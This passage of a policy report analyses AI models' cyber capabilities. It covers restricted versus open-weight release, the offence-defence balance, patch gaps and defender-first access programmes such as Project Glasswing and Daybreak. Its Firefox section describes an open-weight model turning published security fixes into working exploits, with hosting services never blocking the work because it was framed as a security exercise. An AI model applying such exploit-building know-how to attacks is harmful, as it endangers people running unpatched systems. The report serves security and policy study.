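Aisle's and Hacktron's results are compatible because they concern different parts of an attack. A model may recognise a flaw in code selected for it and still be unable to turn that flaw into a working exploit. GLM-5.3, the newest open-weight model, can do at least some of this harder work. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes, already published but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

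### A barrier or a delay

Open-weight models trail restricted ones by four to seven months, so restriction is a poor permanent barrier. If the pattern continues, anyone will be able to download a model with most of today's frontier cyber skills within a year, whatever one company decides. But the delay may still be useful. A developer can also renew it, because by the time open-weight models match its restricted model, it usually has a better one to restrict.

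A restriction can delay attackers who are able to run the open model by at most the measured lag. The delay would be shorter if someone stole the restricted model or resold access to it. Attackers without the hardware or skill to run the open model may wait longer, until somebody sells them a finished tool.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, if they have access to them. Anthropic expects powerful models to favour defenders eventually but thinks attackers could benefit more in the short term. If so, a delay helps when the danger is greatest. A delay also postpones a fall in the price of running capable models. AISI estimated that a long run in one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

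Uren thinks the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals will fail, and wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. Woodward and Rogoyski give this view some support, writing that AI-assisted campaigns so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which attackers can exploit without a frontier model. A few months may also be too short for the defenders who most need them. Papadatos told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He was arguing against publishing dangerous capabilities, but a hospital that slow would also get little done in four months.

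Uren is persuasive about ordinary break-ins, where attackers had substitutes before Anthropic withheld anything, but he goes too far in calling the whole debate moot. When he wrote in June, no open-weight model was known to build complete browser exploits, and that ability arrived two months later. A two-month delay gives a browser maker ample time to fix flaws, since it can send a repair to most of its users within days, but a hospital scanner whose software nobody updates is no safer afterwards.

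## Whether the same capability helps repair or attack more

A few months' delay helps defenders only if they use it to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Capable models speed up both repair and attack, so whether to release one depends partly on which it speeds up more.

### What the offence-defence balance means

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war have used the idea to study weapons such as the machine gun. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied it to research by asking whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more. The same question applies to publishing a model.

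According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), "offense-defense balance" can refer to how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. These measures can give different results. For example, AI could make break-ins cheaper and easier but still reduce total damage by helping companies contain them. Total damage is the most useful measure for deciding whether to release a model because it reflects both effects.

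In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, how much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For a model like GLM-5.3, that probably means people who can rent a server and direct the model's work but can't write a browser exploit. States gain less because they have substitutes for the model, and people who can't get it running also gain less.

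For knowledge of a weakness to help defenders, they have to be able to use it, someone has to work on a remedy, an effective remedy has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

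Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help security less than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits people's habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can patch those. Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mainly of models that generate text and speech. They thought defenders did best in software security, so their pessimism applies less to a model that finds software flaws, provided that people write and install the patches.

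### When both sides invest more

A better model has much the same effect as both sides hiring more researchers. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the effect of such growth in investment. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that further investment in cybersecurity tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. This pattern does not hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that they found wide variation among military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack.

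A small invented calculation shows why the advantage can change sides. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability $p$ of finding any particular one. They search independently, and defenders repair whatever they find at once. The number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is then, on average,

$$100 \, p \, (1-p)$$

If $p$, the share of flaws each side finds, is 10%, attackers have nine usable flaws. They have 25 when $p$ is 50%, and nine again when it is 90%. Better searching by both sides therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders.

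An attacker may need only one flaw, though. If both sides find 90% of the flaws, the chance that attackers have at least one that defenders missed is above 99.9%. If both find 99%, the chance is about 63%. Defenders therefore have to find nearly every flaw before attackers are likely to have none left to use, and programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. But two sides using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first.

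The least realistic assumption is that defenders repair everything at once. Speed matters even after a break-in has begun. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a system in which defenders try to detect an intruder before the intruder gets through every layer of defence. A small loss of speed relative to the attacker raises the risk as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can compensate by adding layers or by slowing everything down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

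### From a flaw to an installed repair

To remove a flaw, defenders have to find it, confirm it is real, write and release a patch, and get people to install it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | How AI helps defenders | How AI helps attackers | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches large amounts of code | Does the same search | Deciding what to search |
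| Confirming | Writes a test that triggers the flaw | Tries exploits until one works | Checking each report |
| Writing the patch | Drafts a change | Attackers skip this step | Reviewing the change for side effects |
| Releasing | Helps test the new version | Works out the flaw from the published change | Coordinating the release |
| Installing | Can help find outdated systems | Adapts exploits to systems without the patch | Scheduling updates and fixing what they break |

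Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add up the cost of such work as

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

Here $C_G$ is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, $C_V$ of confirming that the flaws are real, and $C_I$ of showing how much harm they could do. $C_R$ is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and $C_T$ is the cost to maintainers of prioritising, reviewing and shipping them. AI has made generating reports very cheap, but the useful figure is the cost per genuine flaw, which can be high even for a model that is cheap to run if it raises many false alarms.

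Anthropic's early work on Firefox shows how much checking this involves. In two weeks Claude Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, about one in five, and rated 14 of those high-severity. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that confirming each report would take between half an hour and two hours. At $100 to $250 an hour, confirming all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, compared with the $5,000 to $20,000 they assume for running the model. The figures are illustrative because neither company has published its costs.

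Volunteer maintainers, unlike commercial security teams, can't budget for the time it takes to check bug reports. One plausible report can force a volunteer to work out how an unfamiliar part of the program works, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Having AI write the patches doesn't solve the problem either. In mid-November 2026 Mozilla began requiring most outside contributors to have a bug assigned to them before they submit a fix, according to Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu*. Mozilla cited the growing use of AI tools and the burden that unsolicited changes put on reviewers.

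Attackers don't need a reviewer's approval, and they need only one exploit to work. But they have to do a lot of extra work to turn a flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections.

Most flaws are never known to be attacked. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, showing that attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 by the end of that year. Of the vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, 29% were attacked on or before the day they were published. A model that finds a thousand more flaws therefore does not cause a thousand more attacks, but defenders may have no time to fix the flaws that attackers do exploit.

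### How patching speed changes exposure

We can compare the effects of an earlier exploit and faster patching with an invented example. Suppose 100,000 systems have the same flaw and a patch comes out on day 0. Every 20 days, administrators install it on half of the systems that still lack it. An exploit appears on day 10. Each day that a system is unpatched while the exploit exists counts as one exposed system-day.

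With $N$ systems, a halving time of $h$ days and an exploit on day $t_0$, total exposure is

$$E = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} N \cdot 2^{-t/h} \, dt = \frac{N h}{\ln 2} \cdot 2^{-t_0/h}$$

| Exploit appears | Time to patch half the remaining systems | Exposed system-days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 20 days | 2.04 million |
| Day 1 | 20 days | 2.79 million |
| Day 1 | 10 days | 1.35 million |

If attackers get the exploit nine days earlier, exposure rises by 37%. Defenders can cancel that increase by cutting the halving time from 20 days to just under 15. If they cut it to ten days, exposure is about a third lower than it was before AI helped either side.

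This looks encouraging for defenders, but it depends on the exploit appearing after the patch. Every day an exploit exists before the patch adds another 100,000 system-days of exposure, which faster installation can't prevent.

The formula also applies only if everyone eventually installs the patch. If 5,000 of the systems never get it, they add about 1.8 million system-days in the year after the exploit appears, nearly as many as the other 95,000 systems combined. A model that helps well-run organisations repair their systems faster does nothing for those 5,000. System-days also don't measure harm, since a hospital's records server counts the same as a forgotten test machine.

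### Mozilla's repairs

Mozilla has produced the best-documented evidence that the capability helps defenders. For Firefox 150, it reported 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview and rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources. Because these flaws were repaired, the figures are much stronger evidence than a count of suspected flaws.

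Mozilla built its search with the model on systems it already had for testing Firefox automatically. Those systems removed duplicates, tracked each flaw and checked the patches before release. Few software makers have anything comparable, so the same model would probably help most of them less.

Some of the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox could be used to break into a computer only in combination with another flaw. Firefox handles web pages inside a sandbox that limits what a malicious page can reach. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), these flaws would let an attacker out of the sandbox, but only after a different flaw had given the attacker control of the part of Firefox inside it. Fixing them still helps because it removes pieces of possible attacks.

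Defenders do best in the calculation above when they find nearly all the flaws, which a browser maker might hope to do eventually. Later results suggest that Mozilla has not yet done this for Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, available only to a few security specialists, found another 81 flaws after Mozilla had searched the code with several generations of frontier models. Mozilla rated all of them critical, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

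The same article shows how closely attack and repair are linked. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs many servers, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them for 166 using the same search tool. OpenAI had reported 304 critical flaws to the maintainers with draft patches and was still working on the rest. Attackers with the same model would have produced the exploits without the patches.

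Counts of repaired flaws are also a poor measure of how safe a program has become, because a count can rise through more flaws, better searching or a change in how flaws are listed. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, of which OpenAI had reported 41, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). But Mozilla used to group the memory flaws its own staff found under one number, and had recently started listing them separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that software makers don't have to assign public numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

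### When a repair helps attackers

Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive them. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but an attacker who recognises one can work out the flaw from it. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the patch gap.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked without further help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking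 on anything.

GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Z.ai and the other companies hosting the model never refused or blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw from the patch gap, which it could find by reading the fixes, with another that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159. The experiment, run by outside researchers using an openly released model, therefore also led to a repair.

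An attacker might not get the same result for $1,000. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. It spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might change that, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

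Keeping the source code secret would help only partly. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Epoch AI's study shows that, for Firefox at least, attackers no longer need a restricted model.

Programmes that give selected defenders early access to frontier models, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, therefore also give attackers more clues, because they produce more fixes and attackers can learn from each published fix how to exploit systems that don't have it yet. Suppose a fix is public for a week before the patch is released, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit. In the example of 100,000 systems, the other five days add 500,000 exposed system-days before anyone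 can install the patch.

Firefox and Chrome both moved to weekly updates in 2026, although Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times. An attacker who works out one flaw from a published fix would then have fewer clues to the other flaw needed to escape the sandbox. These changes take little work compared with finding hundreds more flaws, but they suit software that updates itself.

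### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five serious security problems became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron later recorded what happened to each one.

| What was affected | Repair or containment | Exploitation known by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language behind many websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
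| Brotli, Google's data compression software | 21 October | A US agency listed it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a media server used mostly at home | Early August | Confirmed attacks that installed cryptocurrency miners |
| GitLab, a platform for storing code | 21 October | None reported for this flaw; attempts against an earlier one |
| eMudhra, a company that vouches for websites' identity | 17 October | None confirmed |

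The evidence that AI caused any of this is weak. The research company Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on servers belonging to the attackers who took over the firewalls, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt against PHP four days before the flaw became public and could not tell how the attacker had learned the details so early. The attacker could have found them with a capable model or obtained them through a leak. The open-weight models that Hacktron tested failed to adapt the PHP exploit to new targets, which makes it less likely that such a model developed the attack unaided.

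Many attempts also failed. When the security company ELLIO replayed a recorded attack on Brotli in its laboratory, the final stage failed in all 50 tries. In its own data, Wiz, another security company, had seen no complete, successful attack through the PHP flaw.

The episode is more informative about patching. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet fell by about 67% in the first week after the PHP flaw became public. That is a halving every four or five days, much faster than in the invented example, yet nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable after that week. The attacks on Plex users began a day after a detailed account of the flaws appeared, when a patch had been available for more than two months.

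Even careful administrators made mistakes. The maintainers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system, tried to protect their GitLab server against the earlier flaw but installed the version just before the one that fixed it. After attackers targeted the server, the maintainers upgraded again, but their setup lacked a component containing the fix. They found no evidence that the attackers had got in but could not rule it out, so they rebuilt the server and reset every password. A model that finds flaws in code would not have prevented these mistakes, though one that checks running systems might have.

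### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before these disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, with risk rising faster but not jumping suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 was about as skilled, and little seemed to have changed in the month or more since its weights became public.

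In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a new period of instability. He still thought some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminals' hands would be "an actual disaster".

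Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in causing harm. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. Lambert also took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, but they could just as well be a sign that it has little capacity left.

A larger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what would have happened in April is that, by August, defenders had spent four months repairing flaws with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in April, attackers would have had it while many of those flaws, including some of the 271 in Firefox, were still unrepaired. The restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may therefore partly explain why the weeks after GLM-5.3's release were quiet.

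Those weeks are evidence against the prediction that any open-weight model with Mythos Preview's skills would quickly cause a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against slower damage, because organisations can take months to notice a break-in. October's events don't settle the matter either, since little connects them to AI.

### Biology, where there is no patch

The argument that restriction mostly hurts defenders relies on features of software that biology lacks. Someone who finds a software flaw also knows what to repair. Understanding how a pathogen causes harm can help researchers look for a treatment, but it doesn't supply one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV.

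Even where a vaccine is possible, it takes far longer to arrive than a software patch and may come months or years after an attack. Meanwhile, a contagious disease would spread from person to person, so the harm could grow each day, whereas the number of unpatched computers shrinks over time.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that even a very capable biological model might not easily find cures for harmful agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. That is one study, and AI can also help defenders, for instance by speeding up vaccine design or outbreak detection.

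Safeguards that block questions about dangerous pathogens will still sometimes hinder legitimate researchers. But far fewer people need to ask such questions than need help securing software, and most of these researchers work at institutions that a developer can check. Managed access is therefore likely to exclude a smaller share of biology's defenders than of software maintainers.

The best argument against restriction in biology is that models may add little to what attackers could already do. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The models gave no measurable help with completing the whole series, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from mid-2025.

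Developers have been more worried about later models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 states that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company judged that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns people with money and training, whom the trial did not study.

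Even if the risk is small, the comparison with software matters for a decision about open weights. A widely available model that finds software flaws lets thousands of programmers repair them. Most people have no defensive use for dangerous biological knowledge, so a developer that filters it out of a model's training data takes little from defenders.

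## Giving defenders the model first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest cyber models to selected defenders before anyone else. They were trying to keep the models from attackers while still getting some of the repairs the models could make possible.

### Differential access

This approach is an example of differential access, which Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe in *Beyond Glasswing* as shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. In a May 2025 report, they and their co-authors coined the term and complained that developers usually consider the harm an ability could do without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. They distinguished three approaches.

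| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities, or ones that open models already have | Everyone, or particular defenders whom the developer actively helps | Little oversight of use |
| Manage access | Medium and higher risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Complicated to run; can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by default | The highest risk, such as giving petty criminals a state's abilities | A select few defenders | Everyone else is unprepared if attackers get a similar model |

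To choose between them, a developer first rates each of the model's cyber skills from 0 to 6, where 3 corresponds to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 6 to a well-resourced state. The highest score in any one skill becomes the model's overall rating. The developer then considers each defender's maturity (how securely and competently it could use the model) and criticality (how much other people depend on it).

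In the 2025 report's sample scheme for managed access, major security vendors and makers of operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Start-ups, smaller vendors and security researchers can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the model with the ordinary safeguards.

Organisations that provide critical services often lack the expertise to supervise such a model. A water utility, for example, may supply a whole town but employ nobody who could do it. The report therefore favours giving the model first to software suppliers and security companies, whose work also protects organisations like the utility. For the most dangerous models, it suggests that a government or another operator keep sole access and use the model to test other organisations' defences.

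Ee, Kraprayoon and their co-authors admit that a model's skill is only a rough proxy for risk, which also depends on who adopts the model and what they attack. Other companies can raise a model's skill cheaply by adding software tools, and attackers may find a substitute.

### The older question of how long to keep a flaw secret

Responsible disclosure of software flaws involves a smaller version of this choice. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder usually publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor releases one sooner. In the meantime, an attacker may discover the same flaw.

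Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this wait in 2008. In their model, a public body decides how long the vendor has before the flaw becomes public. The vendor bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The public body can reduce the total harm by shortening the period, which gets the vendor to release the patch sooner.

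A defender-first window has no such deadline. It ends when somebody else releases a comparable model, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. No single company is responsible for fixing every flaw a new model could find, and Anthropic does not threaten to publish its model if its partners are slow.

The two periods can also conflict. A vendor that learned of a flaw in mid-June could follow the 90-day convention and still have no patch when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

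### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos Preview to scan their own code and open-source programs. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

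Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, the model found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic chose these examples itself, but the software's maintainers have patched all of the flaws.

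By 22 May about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. It gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source code, 22 May 2026 | Number |
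|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but it rated many as more severe than they were. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90 days had yet to pass and that it had probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that it was adding work for people who were already overworked. Companies repairing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could use.

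In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, after each had met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access, but its programme then had about 200 members. Later that month a US government directive interrupted access to the successor model, Mythos 5.

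In August Anthropic began offering some customers the model's results without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic can therefore serve organisations it would not trust with direct access. The list of flaws is still sensitive. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program, so Anthropic has to catch attackers who submit one as their own.

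On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. The latest model, Mythos 5.2, costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some incident responders may find that hard to accept when the data is evidence from a break-in, although eligible customers can keep an exemption they already had.

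### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI admitted more people sooner. In February 2026 it started a pilot, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside what was then its most capable cyber model. In April it expanded the programme to hundreds of teams and thousands of individuals whose identity it had verified. It also trained a version of GPT-5.4 to be more permissive about security work, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a plan OpenAI published that month to include federal, state and local government, and to reach smaller infrastructure operators through intermediaries.

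The successor programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the participants came from 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI also committed $1 billion over six months, mostly for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) stresses that this commitment subsidises access and is not a cash grant to each organisation.

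Exame also reports results from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers reproduce each suspected flaw, remove duplicates and test a patch before the maintainers decide whether to accept it. By 25 October the project had 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects and had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 new faults, none of which broke a security protection. This is a respectable result, though the company was assessing its own work, and it means there was about one new fault to fix for every six changes.

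European public agencies have completed smaller jobs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that all four now have fixes. Poland's national response team helped find six flaws in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. Agencies can wait to announce such work until it is finished, so these examples are little help in estimating how many flaws remain unfixed elsewhere.

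OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on 21 October, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI gives defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. The rules for hosting companies would cover open-weight models only when they run in commercial data centres. OpenAI also asks governments to encourage investment in security and strengthen public institutions. This support matters because a small utility cannot meet a new legal duty without money for the work.

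### Four defenders

Giving defenders a model first protects an organisation only if someone able to defend that organisation gets the model, uses it to put defences in place, and finishes before attackers find a substitute.

A large bank has the best chance of benefiting from early access. JPMorganChase was a partner from the first day and has the staff to act on what Mythos Preview finds. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account. But a bank can repair only the code it controls. For everything else, it has to wait for its suppliers' updates and test them before installing them.

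A volunteer maintainer can apply for access to the model but receives reports even without it, because others are already searching the code. Maintainers are short of time. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If Anthropic's $4 million donation were split evenly among the 1,000 or more projects the company searched, each would get at most $4,000. That would buy 16 to 40 hours of work at the hourly rates Pesoli and colleagues assumed for checking reports. A further $35 million, announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude. Patch the Planet addresses the shortage of time more directly because its engineers do much of the checking, though two-thirds of its findings still had no patch in October.

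A small water utility was unlikely to get early access. Anthropic admitted water providers in June, but it estimated that an attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI's subsidy is meant for small utilities, and a pilot with a US information-sharing centre for state and local bodies adds training and hands-on help. But it began after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. The utility can still use stronger models than that one, so it has some chance of getting ahead of attackers. Because it runs mostly other companies' software, it may need a technician more than a search for unknown flaws.

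A hospital in a poor country would struggle to qualify for either programme. OpenAI's subsidy starts in the United States and will then extend to "partner countries", and Anthropic put far larger organisations first. The hospital benefits indirectly if its computers automatically install fixes to Firefox or Linux. But an old scanner that no longer gets updates may be in more danger than before, because published fixes also help attackers.

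### Promoting access as well as managing it

In Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown. Lockdowns gave countries time to develop and distribute vaccines, but did little lasting good where a country reopened before vaccinating its most vulnerable people. In their view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered a concrete plan for using that access to protect the organisations that need protection most.

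Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme that would first decide whom to help, giving priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and to software that many of them share. Developers, security companies and operators would then turn general models into tools for specific workplaces. For example, a US health research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital to test them safely. Finally, engineers would go to organisations that cannot install such tools themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this, because security companies have little reason to build products for a small and varied group of customers with tight budgets.

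This is the best answer to the complaint that access without money and staff protects nobody, and OpenAI's training, utility meetings and subsidies have since moved in this direction. But Ee and Kraprayoon concede that training skilled staff could take years, and they put the lag of open-weight models at about eight months, longer than most recent estimates, so their programme is unlikely to be finished within any one window. Trained staff and working tools would still be there when the next model arrives, so they are worth paying for even if they come too late for the current one.

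### Who counts as a defender

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The two private companies were deciding who could use the best cybersecurity tools while considering going public, and they can earn money from every customer they approve. The need to choose among applicants justifies a selection process but does not show that the developer should run it. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might be better suited to run such projects in the medium term. Until one exists, published criteria and a way to appeal would help rejected applicants.

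Deciding who counts as a "defender" is also a political choice. Daybreak's approved users include defence and law-enforcement organisations, some of which break into other people's systems as part of their job. Vetting can establish who they are and what they say they will do, but a military that learns of an unknown flaw may prefer to keep it secret.

Early access also favours established companies. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all of which sell security products. A start-up without the model had to compete with companies that had it. The argument for starting with large vendors is that each can protect thousands of customers at once, so a developer with few places to offer does more good that way. This is convincing for a head start of a few weeks but less so for one of a year. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*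 (2026) reports that OpenAI has let participating vendors build its models into their products since June. This protects more customers, but a start-up still needs OpenAI's approval.

Some approved researchers say that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI released the new GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers first.

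Admitting more users makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its access during the window (an invented figure). With $n$ organisations, the chance of at least one such failure is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

That is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Such a failure is less serious with a hosted model, because the developer can close the account. OpenAI has added stricter identity checks for GPT-6 Cyber and has the model check in more often during high-risk work.

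Neither company can withdraw a leaked list of flaws. In May, Anthropic held a list of 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. An attacker who stole that list would not have needed the model that found them.

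## Releasing weights openly with testing, staging and upkeep

Nobody can recall published weights, so open stewardship depends mostly on what a developer does before release. It would have seven steps, some of which remain much more effective than others once the weights are public.

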